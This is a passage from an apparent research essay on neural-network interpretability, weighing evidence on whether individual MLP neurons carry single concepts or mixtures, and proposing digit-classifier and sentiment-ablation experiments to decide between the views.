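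In the November 2026 reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters points out that researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in new situations, so it matters which inputs they study. inneratom-ai questions how few neurons a model needs. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 active neurons per token to keep its prediction error nearly unchanged. That is too many for a person to read, but it doesn't contradict the figure of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, since predicting ordinary text takes far more than one grammatical rule.

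### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of the inputs that make it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of those inputs did not mention John.

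Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, which answers the objection that each layer might encode concepts in its own way.

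The result concerns only whether a neuron adds unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still add one concept in cookery texts and an unrelated one in legal texts, so the result does not settle whether each neuron has a single meaning. But it does weaken the usual evidence for polysemantic neurons, which consists mostly of lists of inputs.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Steering at one strength therefore can't establish what a direction means. Hewitt searched for this vector, so the result doesn't show that the directions a model forms by itself behave this way. The doubt about steering strength also applies to Hornischer and Leitgeb's *Titanic* experiment, which used very different strengths for the two sentiments.

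The two views may also be right about different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress many concepts into the residual stream but not into the neurons of the feed-forward (MLP) layers, partly because compression everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, the new evidence for neurons does not support Hornischer and Leitgeb's sentiment experiment, because the units they scored were coordinates of the residual stream.

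### What each side would predict for digits and sentiment

An ordinary digit classifier can't settle the dispute because 128 hidden neurons can represent ten digits with little compression, so both sides can expect readable neurons. The predictions differ if researchers shrink the hidden layer to a handful of neurons and train many copies from different random starting points. Cammarata reports that smaller image networks group similar things together, such as many kinds of car. On that view, digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, should consistently share a neuron across copies. Superposition allows more arbitrary pairs. Since each image shows only one digit, a network could represent any two digits with the same neuron without interference, and the pairs should vary between copies.

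For sentiment, the test should use the feed-forward neurons of a recent language model. Researchers could rank the neurons by how much they contribute to the model's positive or negative answers, ablate increasing numbers of them, and do the same with sparse autoencoder features. If Arora and colleagues' result carries over, accuracy should fall about as fast for neurons as for features. Shone and Dunlap's findings suggest that most of these neurons would also add something recognisable, such as a push towards words of praise. If neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures, researchers should have to ablate more neurons than features to reduce accuracy by the same amount, and this should do more damage to unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic or grammar.

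Neither side needs to predict another sentiment neuron like the one from 2017. If 200 neurons turned out to carry the model's judgement of a review, the neuron view would have succeeded, but "this neuron represents sentiment" would still describe almost every one of them poorly.
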